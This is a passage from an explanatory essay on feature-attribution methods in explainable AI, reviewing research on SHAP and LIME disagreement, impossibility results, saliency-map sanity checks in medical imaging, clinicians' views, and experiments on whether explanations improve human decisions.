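The conditional version did better on a question about the world. The researchers used data on 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They then trained a model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it also credited genes the model had ignored.

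An applicant or a judge usually wants to know about the model, so the interventional version is the better default for explaining decisions. The conditional version could give race some of the credit for a prediction by a model that never uses race, which is the mistake Rudin accused ProPublica of making about COMPAS. Chen, Janizek and colleagues see a benefit in this, because it can alert an auditor that other features are standing in for race. That works only if the auditor knows that credit for race doesn't mean the model uses race.

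### How often the methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) gave these conflicts their usual name in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. They interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

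Nearly all interviewees (24) said that the raw numbers from different methods are not comparable. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the output. The researchers turned these concerns into six measures, where 1 means complete agreement. The table includes the scores for LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs.

| Measure | What it compares | LIME and Kernel SHAP on photographs |
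|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of top features that both methods list | 0.95 |
| Rank agreement | Share that both list in the same position | 0.85 |
| Sign agreement | Share that both list with the same direction | 0.92 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and direction | 0.82 |
| Rank correlation | Overall similarity of two rankings | 0.90 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both put in the same order | 0.93 |

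These scores are high, but the methods agreed much less on other data. Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods that use gradients, or how fast the output changes as a feature changes slightly. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of their top 11 words in the same position (a rank agreement below 0.1).

For a neural network trained on the seven features of the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was somewhat higher. But the researchers compared the top five of only seven features, and any two such lists share at least three, so the score could not fall below 0.6 however much the methods disagreed.

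Disagreement generally increased with the number of features. It was at least as great for neural networks as for logistic regression. The researchers suggest that complex models are harder to approximate, so each method may make different errors.

Some explanations may conflict because the methods measure different things, rather than because one is wrong. On the tabular data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered copies of the input. Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with a method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value. But methods from different pairs disagreed strongly, as we would expect if the first pair measures sensitivity to small changes and the second measures a feature's contribution to the output. Krishna and colleagues did not test which explanations were faithful, so they could not separate errors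 from differences in what the methods measure.

### How data scientists choose between them

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from industry, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. Each participant saw five pairs. When they noticed a disagreement, they could choose one explanation or answer that it depends.

Participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it. They chose the method that multiplies the gradient by the feature's value in 7% of the disagreements that involved that method. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched intuition. Nearly a quarter of the time, participants said that LIME and SHAP were the right tools for tabular data.

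People who choose between explanations by intuition, like those who check explanations against expert knowledge, could discard one that looks wrong and miss a real problem. For example, one participant noticed that an explanation relied only on age and race, and suggested that the underlying data might be biased.

Fourteen participants had met such conflicts in their own work. Seven settled them with personal rules, such as using the method that was easiest to implement, and five had no way to settle them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. These numbers are small, but they fit the newer survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, in which people often chose methods for convenience.

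### Remedies that produce agreement

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree about it, with developers deciding how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users some confusion, but two methods can still agree on the wrong reason. A bank that changes its model to make the explanations agree may also change who gets a loan. The paper takes no position on how reliable explanations are and presents them as one signal among several.

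*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) suggests that some instability is unavoidable. Suppose two features are correlated, and two equally good models rank them in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model is unstable, because it has to change when the bank swaps one model for the other. A stable ranking either is wrong about one of the models or leaves the two features unranked, which makes it incomplete. So no ranking of the two features can be faithful, stable and complete.

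The paper also estimates how uneven the credit can be. For a model made of many small decision trees, the paper's basic formula for the ratio between two features' attributions is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, one feature would get about five times as much credit as the other. This figure is only a rough guide because the paper adds a correction to the formula to fit experimental results.

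A computer has checked the proof, and the argument is simple enough to follow by hand. But the proof concerns explanations across different models, while Krishna and colleagues compared explanations of a single model. An applicant refused by a bank needs a faithful account of the model the bank used, even if that account would not hold for another model it might have trained. Stability across models matters more to a scientist who wants to know which gene affects a disease. The paper offers a template for disclosing instability, which seems better than hiding it.

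### A zero that does not mean "no effect"

Other critics argue that even one method's attributions can mislead. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether a user can tell from an attribution how changing one feature would change the output. A refused applicant wants to know this, as does a developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark.

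The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. A method is linear if, when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's effect. The theorem does not apply to LIME, which is not complete.

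The theorem also assumes that some of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user cares about, and a single distant training example can be enough. It further assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave one way near the case and another way farther away. Neural networks usually meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

A model with one feature shows why the method fails. Completeness requires the attribution to equal the output for this case minus the average output. If both are 0.3, the attribution is zero, whether the output is rising steeply at this point, falling steeply or not changing. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same can happen with any number of features. A flexible enough model can behave in any way near the case and still receive any attribution, because its behaviour elsewhere can make up the difference.

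They express the result in terms of two error rates. Suppose a user wants to decide whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. Specificity is the chance of recognising a model in which it rises, and sensitivity is the chance of recognising one in which it falls. Both refer to the worst case among all such models. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based only on a SHAP value can guarantee a better result than a coin toss, which gets both right half the time.

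Because the worst-case result might not apply to the models people actually train, the researchers trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and checked the attributions by changing one feature at a time. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method did about as well as guessing on images. The datasets were small and standard, but the results still give reason to doubt advice to applicants that is based on SHAP.

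As an example of the mistake's practical consequences, Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain entry criteria had no effect on patients' survival. That conclusion may be true, but the Shapley values cannot establish it.

They propose defining the question and testing the model directly. For example, a developer can find out whether ten pixels of a watermark matter by varying those pixels and watching the output. For a model whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a meaningful effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows very quickly with the number of features, so this works best for testing a narrow suspicion. Counterfactuals are the same kind of direct test.

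### Credit for features that do not matter

Huang and Marques-Silva raise a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if removing any feature from it would remove the guarantee. They show that, in the same prediction, an irrelevant feature can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant one has a value of zero.

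Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a job or has no debts, and all four combinations are equally common. An applicant with a job and debts gets the loan because the job alone guarantees approval, so the debts make no difference to the decision. The Shapley formula still gives the debts −0.125 and the job +0.375, because the lender approves 75% of applicants overall but only half of those with debts.

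The two features are independent, so the interventional and conditional Shapley values are the same, and correlation is not the cause. A better approximation would not help, because these values are exact.

The negative number is defensible, since debts lower the chance of approval when nothing else is known about the applicant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that predates this dispute, treats Shapley values and minimal sufficient sets as equally valid explanations of a prediction. Shapley values average over other cases, while minimal sets concern only the case being explained.

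This defence is weaker when the irrelevant feature ranks first. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) describes a small decision tree with four features, in which the only irrelevant one has the largest Shapley value, so a user who reads the chart from the top would start with the one feature that played no part in guaranteeing the result. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can also outrank relevant ones in larger functions with yes-or-no inputs. The proofs establish that such functions exist, but not how often a bank or hospital would encounter one.

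### Errors that the methods do find

Researchers can still use attributions to look for faults despite these objections. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model to tell whether messages from online discussion groups were about Christianity or atheism. It was right in 94% of test cases, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

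The model's accuracy was only 57.3% on a new collection of web pages about religion. A second model, trained after the researchers had removed many of the misleading words, scored 69.0% on the web pages but did worse than the first model on the original test, at 88.6%. Someone who relied on the original test would therefore have chosen the worse model. Most people who saw explanations chose the better one, although they had no training in machine learning. They also did well with a cruder explanation method, so their success was not due to LIME alone.

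In another experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which only the wolves stood in snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, first without explanations and then with them. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25, and the number who trusted the model fell from 10 to 3. No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change.

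The discussion-group experiment is stronger evidence because the web pages provided an independent check. In another test, people with no training in machine learning used LIME's explanations to choose words to delete, and the retrained models did better on the web pages.

Disagreement also shrinks when users specify the question they want answered. SHAP's interventional and conditional versions agree when features are independent, and Bilodeau and colleagues note that all the methods they tested correctly describe how a linear model responds to changes in its inputs. But for a complex model, users who specify their question may find that neither SHAP nor LIME answers it.

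### Two explainers in one security tool

*More Questions than Answers?* (Suh, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a project at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, that found both the benefits and the conflicts when it added SHAP and LIME to a tool for cybersecurity analysts. A neural network estimated whether each file of Python code implemented machine learning, so that analysts could decide which files needed more testing. The tool highlighted the words that counted for or against the network's answer.

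The highlighting helped analysts notice odd behaviour in the model. One asked whether it should be using words like "def" or "print", which appear in all kinds of Python programs. The explanations also showed that the model took "numpy", a general library for numerical work, as a sign of machine learning. That could be a fault, since the model gave an 87.4% chance of machine learning to a file named "uses_np_no_ml.py", which, judging by its name, used numpy but contained no machine learning.

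Suh and colleagues used both SHAP and LIME partly because they hoped the combination would be more robust. But SHAP sometimes marked a word as strong support for the model's answer while LIME marked the same word as strong evidence against it. The researchers call these contradictions their biggest challenge, and say they confused users and could make them distrust the model. Some analysts also mistook the explanations for the model and expected SHAP and LIME to correct its errors.

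These impressions come from demonstrations, not a formal evaluation, but the pattern is plausible. An analyst can question the word "print" without knowing exactly what its score means, but resolving a conflict between two scores requires knowing what each one measures.

Suh and colleagues consider it essential to add more explanation methods. This could easily create more conflicts for analysts who have little time to resolve them. A button that deletes a highlighted word and reruns the classifier would probably help more, because the analyst could see whether the prediction changes.

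## Heat maps in medical imaging

For photographs and scans, feature attribution usually produces a saliency map, a heat map of the pixels that mattered most to the output. A radiologist might see a chest X-ray labelled "pneumonia" with a red patch over one lung. Researchers disagree about whether the patch really shows where the model found the disease, and about whether doctors should use such maps when making decisions about a patient.

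### From gradient to heat map

An image classifier turns the pixels into a score for each possible label. The simplest saliency map measures how fast one score changes as each pixel becomes slightly brighter:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here x is the image, S is the score for the label, and E(x) contains one number per pixel. Software computes all the numbers in one backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels, and draws larger numbers in hotter colours.

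A gradient describes only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that the score depends on. Suppose the score rises steadily with the brightness of a spot, reaches 1 when the brightness is 50 out of 100, and then stays there. If the spot's brightness is 100, a slight change doesn't affect the score, so the gradient is zero even though the spot is the whole reason for the score.

Integrated Gradients solves this by starting from a baseline, usually a black image, and brightening it gradually until it becomes the real one:

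E(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The baseline is x̄, and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the real image). The integral is the average gradient along this path. In the example, the gradient is 0.02 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.01. The spot is 100 units brighter than the baseline, so it gets 100 × 0.01 = 1, the full score.

With a black baseline, x − x̄ is zero for any black pixel, so the pixel's attribution is zero however much the model relies on it. This matters for chest X-rays, where air looks dark and air in the wrong place can be a sign of a collapsed lung.

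Grad-CAM works on a coarser scale. An image network contains filters that respond to patterns such as textures, and each filter produces a grid recording where it found its pattern. Grad-CAM takes the grids from the last layer of filters and combines them:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Aᵏ is the grid from filter k, Z is the number of cells in it, and αₖ is the average effect of those cells on the score. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which leaves only evidence for the label. Suppose αₖ is 0.8 for one grid and −0.3 for another. A cell with a value of 5 in the first grid and 2 in the second gets 0.8 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. A cell with values of 1 and 4 gets −0.4, which ReLU changes to 0. The software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the image, which is why Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

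### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They first replaced the learned weights with random numbers, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back towards the input. They did this in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and repeated the test on small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, so its maps should look different.

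| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures the effect of a tiny change in each pixel | Changes |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the grids of the last layer of filters | Changes |
| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients between a baseline and the image | Signs change, but the object's outline stays visible |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes a gradient but discards negative values on the way back | No change |
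| Guided Grad-CAM | Multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM | No change |

Someone looking at a Guided Backpropagation map of a bird therefore could not tell whether the network had learned to recognise birds. The researchers got strikingly similar pictures from an edge detector, a simple program that traces sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird was still recognisable in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, largely because the method multiplies by the pixel values, which makes the original image show through. But pixels that had counted in favour of the label no longer reliably did so. With signs included, the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost immediately. A display that shows only the size of each attribution would hide these changes in sign.

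In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels and did no better than guessing on new images. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed again. Guided Backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the label. The medical equivalent would be a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If its maps looked like those of a properly trained network, they could not be explaining how a scan relates to the correct diagnosis.

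### Does failing the test condemn a method?

Passing the test proves little, because a map of random noise that changes with the weights would pass too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) confirmed this in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, where uninformative maps easily got high scores. They also found that when researchers randomise only the upper layers, strong signals from the lower layers still tend to have a strong effect on the output. Even a faithful map should therefore keep some of its original shape, which is a reason to be lenient with methods that fail.

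*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the verdict on Guided Backpropagation more directly. The researchers used images that contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, so they had a good idea of where each map should be bright. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient also passed, so the test did not favor either method.

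The choice of images probably explains much of the conflict. If a photograph shows one bird against a plain background, a method that traces outlines will mark the bird whether or not the network can recognise birds. If an image contains two objects, the method has to single one out. Medical scans contain many structures at once, so the test with two objects may be the closer comparison, although a tumour doesn't stand out from its surroundings as clearly as a digit does.

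Even after the 2021 experiments, it is not safe to judge a map by its appearance. Guided Backpropagation can still produce a convincing picture from a network with random weights, and a doctor has no second network to compare it with. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, says that methods insensitive to the model cannot effectively help users understand its behaviour. This is right about insensitive methods, but whether a particular method is insensitive depends partly on the images. Adebayo and colleagues described their work as a step towards better evaluation, not a verdict on existing methods.

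### Source tags and hospital markings

The best evidence for heat maps comes from faults they helped uncover. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined a classifier that was good at recognising horses. Its heat maps were brightest over a source tag in the corner, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse when the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a car as a horse when they pasted the tag onto a picture of one.

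The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the people around him. The classifier's accuracy did not reveal that it relied on the tag, because the test photographs contained the same tag. The researchers also grouped large numbers of heat maps by similarity, so a person could look for unusual groups instead of inspecting every image.

A similar problem arose in hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with roughly 1% from the other two sources, so a network could do well by recognising the hospital. When the researchers trained a network to identify the hospital, it was right more than 99.9% of the time for the two largest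 sources, and its heat maps highlighted the corners of the images, where radiographers place metal markers.

A pneumonia network trained on X-rays from two of the sources had an AUC of 0.931 on other images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from the third. The test on the third source showed this drop and the heat maps suggested a cause, but neither would have been enough for a developer to fix the network. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, so they did not prove that the pneumonia network used the same markers.

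These discoveries don't show how many faults heat maps miss. To find out, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images and trained networks that demonstrably relied on them. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* tested whether several types of explanation, including feature attribution, would help users who did not know beforehand what to look for. The explanations were ineffective, especially when the artefact was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attributions also sometimes highlighted an artefact when the network did not rely on it.

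A blur has no single location, so a heat map cannot usefully mark it, much like the sepia tint that LIME could not explain. Differences between scanners may be similarly hard to show, because they can affect every pixel slightly. A source tag on a horse photo is much easier to notice because it is small, visible and clearly unrelated to the horse.

The optimists are therefore right that heat maps can reveal faults. But as in certification, finding nothing suspicious in a heat map is poor evidence that a model has no faults.

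### The "false hope" argument

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam published the best-known medical case against relying on explanations such as heat maps, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. They argue that current methods are unlikely to help with decisions about individual patients, and that thorough validation more directly achieves what people want from explanations.

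One example is a heat map of a chest X-ray from a patient with pneumonia. The hottest area contains several features that could have influenced the model, including cloudy lung tissue, the border of the heart and a texture left by the X-ray equipment. The map doesn't show which of them did. A doctor is likely to assume it was the sign they would have looked for themselves, and so conclude that the model reasons like a doctor.

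This objection applies regardless of the results of the randomisation tests. Even a perfectly faithful heat map would leave the doctor guessing, because it shows which part of the image influenced the model but not why. Heat over a diseased lung could mean almost anything, so a map is more informative when the heat is somewhere unexpected. Heat in the corner of an X-ray, for example, is a good reason to investigate.

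Ghassemi and colleagues think explanation methods can help developers build and audit models, but they oppose making explanations a condition for using a model in the clinic. They are conditional supporters, despite the title of their paper.

In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) takes the opposite view of that condition. He writes that without explanations an accurate model "cannot be safely deployed", because clinicians cannot identify its failures, regulators cannot audit its decisions and patients cannot learn the basis of their diagnosis. He acknowledges the argument that people expect too much from explanations for individual patients, and offers his own measurements as evidence for judging it.

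His claim about safety is too strong. Clinicians can find failures by comparing a model's diagnoses with later biopsies, and regulators can inspect results from several hospitals. These checks identify which patients the model misdiagnoses, but a heat map may not. His claim is more convincing when the model's mistake is visible on the image. A pathologist who sees heat over an empty part of a slide can reject that diagnosis immediately, while a validation study gives only the chance that such diagnoses are wrong.

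Others defend explanations because doctors want them. Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, say that hospitals rarely use AI systems, partly because it is often unclear how the systems reach their decisions. Better explanations might well increase use, but this would benefit patients only if the model is accurate, so hospitals would still need to validate it first.

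### Medicines with unknown mechanisms

Doctors also prescribe drugs whose mechanisms nobody fully understands, as LeCun pointed out in the 2017 debate. *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post by CHAI, a British research group on causality in healthcare AI, lists this among the arguments against explainable AI. Evidence-based medicine relies on measured results, so it does not necessarily require knowing how a treatment works.

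The comparison supports Ghassemi and colleagues' main point that a good clinical trial is enough to justify using a model without a heat map, and that a persuasive heat map cannot replace the trial.

But the comparison also makes validation look easier than it is. A tablet has the same ingredients in every hospital, whereas an image model may be used with different equipment, patients and markings. The network trained on chest X-rays did worse on images from another source. Costa da Silva notes that laboratories stain tissue differently, which could affect both a model and its heat maps. A single successful trial is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a drug, and hospitals may need to repeat the checks locally and after each update.

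Drug researchers also study mechanisms to predict side effects and interactions, even though the patient may never hear about the results. Developers use heat maps similarly, and can follow up a strange map with an experiment. The comparison gives little support to the idea that every doctor needs a map for every patient.

Doctors do, however, need to know whom a drug suits and when it is dangerous. *Clinicians' Voice* (Röber, Goedhart and Birbil, 2024) summarises earlier research in which pathologists wanted to know what data a model had learned from and how cautious its decisions were. Such information is closer to a drug's leaflet than to a heat map. For the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low risk, a warning about asthma would have helped doctors more than a map of one patient's lungs.

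Explanations can also encourage doctors to invent causal stories. CHAI describes a model that flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, with an explanation that gives low blood pressure as the main reason. A doctor could easily conclude that the low blood pressure is causing the risk, but treating it might not reduce the risk.

### Conflicting maps of the same tumour

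The Yesil Science news article *AI Explanations for Cancer Diagnosis Face Trade-Offs* (2026) claims that the tools explaining cancer diagnoses "cannot agree on what matters most". The study it covers, by Costa da Silva, has less dramatic results.

Costa da Silva used a public collection of 220,026 small images of lymph nodes from breast cancer patients at two Dutch hospitals. He trained three networks to detect cancer that had spread to the nodes, and they achieved AUCs from 0.968 to 0.987. He then compared their heat maps with tumour outlines that pathologists and trained students had drawn on 2,847 images.

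The first measure in the table is intersection over union, the area that the map and the outline share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. The second is faithfulness, the average fall in the network's predicted probability of cancer as the software replaces the pixels that a method ranks highest, a few at a time. A larger fall indicates a more faithful map.

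| Method | Overlap with pathologists' outlines (best network) | Average fall in probability (three networks) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.06 |
| LIME, average of three versions | 0.49 | 0.53 | 31.7 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 | 14.2 |
| LIME with square patches | 0.44 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that gives different cells different weights, matched the outlines best and came second on faithfulness. SHAP was the most faithful and came third on overlap with the outlines. Grad-CAM did worst on both. The table does not support Yesil Science's stark conclusion that developers must choose between explanations that look right to people and explanations that are true to the model.

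The methods also agreed fairly well with each other. Costa da Silva measured this with the Dice coefficient, which for two areas of equal size is the share of each that overlaps the other. It ranged from 0.52 for Grad-CAM and the square version of LIME to 0.71 for Grad-CAM++ and averaged LIME. He sees the higher figures as evidence that the highlighted regions influenced the networks, and suggests showing pathologists the regions that at least two of the three most similar methods agree on.

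This is a sensible way to reduce clutter, but agreement between methods is weak evidence that their heat maps show what the network relied on. Cancer cells often have large, irregular nuclei that stand out from their surroundings. Several methods could highlight them for that reason alone, as an edge detector would. Repeating the comparison on networks with random weights would show how much of the agreement depends on what the networks had learned.

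Overlap with the pathologists' outlines has a similar problem because it measures plausibility. An image counts as cancerous if there is any tumour in its central square, so a network can classify it correctly without finding the whole tumour. A faithful map might therefore mark only a small part of the tumour and score poorly. The outlines are also imperfect, which limits how high any method could score.

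Some of the statistics are hard to accept. The study reports no significant difference in overlap between Grad-CAM++ and SHAP (p = 0.12), but a gap of 0.06 across nearly 3,000 images should be far larger than chance would produce, and the study's own confidence intervals are far from overlapping. Costa da Silva also reports a correlation of 0.81 between a network's accuracy and how well its maps match the outlines, and suggests that better models produce better explanations. He used only three networks, so the correlation is only weak evidence for this.

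The overlap scores cover only images in which the network correctly found cancer, which is the more serious limitation for doctors. A pathologist most needs help when the network is wrong, and the scores don't show whether the map looks suspicious in those cases. No pathologists used the maps to make diagnoses, and Costa da Silva accepts that a study with pathologists must come before any claim that the maps are ready for clinical use.

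### What clinicians want from explanations

Doctors often say they want explanations. In Wagner and Schlippe's survey of 33 physicians, 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis, and 64% strongly agreed. Of the explanations they saw, they preferred a box drawn around the abnormality with a written report. Unlike a heat map, a report can name what the model supposedly found, though the text may be no more faithful than the map.

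The same survey found that 50% of participants trusted false AI diagnoses across the explanation methods, which is probably an average, since half of 33 is not a whole number. This shows that physicians can value explanations and still fail to catch errors with their help. The explanations did not necessarily cause the mistaken trust, because some physicians might have accepted the diagnoses without them. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a related study of skin diagnoses with nearly 800 participants, in which clinical training greatly reduced the influence of convincing but wrong explanations without eliminating it.

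Clinicians express more varied wishes in interviews. Röber and colleagues interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands with between two and 30 years' experience, from fields including general practice, radiology and surgery. The researchers showed them a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a set of readable rules, all for data in tables, not images.

The clinicians were generally positive about AI but worried about how it would fit into their work and affect their relationship with patients. Feature scores could be hard to believe because they were simple, a quality researchers often praise. Some clinicians were also uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision even if they trusted the AI. Röber and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, and people interested in the subject were more likely to reply, so the interviews are better evidence of what concerns clinicians have than of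 how common those concerns are.

All of them said their daily work involved very little AI for decision support. One attributed the problem in radiology partly to the products, most of which perform a narrow task such as measuring or outlining something. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* cites an American survey in which about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in late 2024. The two findings may be compatible, because the American figure is not limited to tools that support a diagnosis.

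*Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* (Mingels and Penders, 2026) reanalysed separate Dutch interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The clinicians mainly wanted to know how to act on an output and fit it into their work, while the AI experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors. A clinician could not learn from a heat map what to do when they disagree with the model, or who is responsible if they are wrong.

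Healthcare professionals also seem to agree with Ghassemi and colleagues about priorities. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as influences on trust, but participants still consistently asked for explanations as a tool. This combination is reasonable because a doctor can rely on validation to decide whether to use a system, then use an explanation to question a particular output.

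Doctors risk keeping only the explanations that suit them. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, conclude from clinicians' views that differences between explanations are not necessarily a problem, as long as the explanations are consistent with clinicians' reasoning. That may be true for a doctor who wants a reminder of what to check, but relying on this consistency to judge whether the model is right is as unreliable as the data scientists' habit of choosing explanations by intuition.

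*Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study that used clinical scenarios to compare physicians with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactuals. Like refused borrowers, patients may want to know what could lead to a different result. But acting on a counterfactual is riskier in medicine, as the sepsis example shows.

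## Experiments on whether explanations help people decide

Doctors and patients can say which explanations they prefer, but only an experiment can show whether those explanations improve their decisions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 128 of 18,254 papers on explainable AI (0.7%) tested their claims on people. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, drawing on this paper, gives the number as 126, also 0.7%.

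### How reliable is the 0.7%?

Suh and colleagues worked with a librarian to search Scopus, a large database of research publications. They searched titles and abstracts for "XAI", or for words such as "explainable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They kept only the papers in which "human" or "user" came just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "feedback". They checked the remaining 253 papers by hand and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the other 237, 128 had tested explanations on people and 109 had not.

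The second filter is the weak point because its word list does not include "study" or "participants". The phrase "a user study with 200 participants" would not be enough for an abstract to pass. The researchers did not check the roughly 18,000 papers that the filter removed, so 0.7% is a minimum. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviewed only one type of explanation, saliency maps, and found 52 publications with user studies, so 128 for the whole field looks much too low.

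Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times higher, it would be only 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, however, found user studies in 11% of conference papers, and *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) cites an estimate of about 20%. By any of these counts, most papers include no test with people. Suh and colleagues accept that some don't need one. For example, if scientists use an explanation to discover a principle, specialists can check the principle directly.

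Many of the 128 tests also provide little evidence on whether explanations help people decide. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found a method explainable, and others compared the method with an obviously worse alternative. Thirteen of the papers do not report how many people took part.

### The standard experiment

In the usual design, one group makes decisions alone, a second group sees the AI's advice, and a third sees the advice with an explanation. Researchers compare how often each group is right and how appropriately the second and third groups rely on the AI.

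The comparison between advice alone and advice with an explanation matters most. People with an explained system may make better decisions than people with no system only because the AI's predictions are good. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a variation in which researchers show the same person the prediction and the explanation in stages to see what each one changes.

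Suppose people make 100 yes-or-no decisions. They would get 70 right on their own, and the AI gets 80 right. The table shows how they might do with only the AI's advice and with three hypothetical explanations.

| | Correct advice followed (of 80) | Wrong advice followed (of 20) | Agreement with the AI | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 72 | 10 | 82 | 82 |
| Explanation A | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
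| Explanation B | 76 | 16 | 92 | 80 |
| Explanation C | 76 | 6 | 82 | 90 |

The number of correct decisions changes by

extra correct advice followed − extra wrong advice followed

With explanation A, people follow four more pieces of correct advice and four more pieces of wrong advice, so their accuracy stays the same. With B, they follow six more pieces of wrong advice and do no better than if they had let the AI decide everything. A company that measured how often people agreed with the AI would choose B, even though only C helps people tell good advice from bad.

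Explanations can also raise accuracy without helping people spot the AI's errors. If an AI were right in 80 of 100 cases, and an explanation made people 5 percentage points more likely to follow its advice whether it was right or wrong, they would follow four more correct recommendations and one more wrong one. The net gain of three correct decisions would come only from the AI being right most of the time.

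### The experiments that made researchers doubtful

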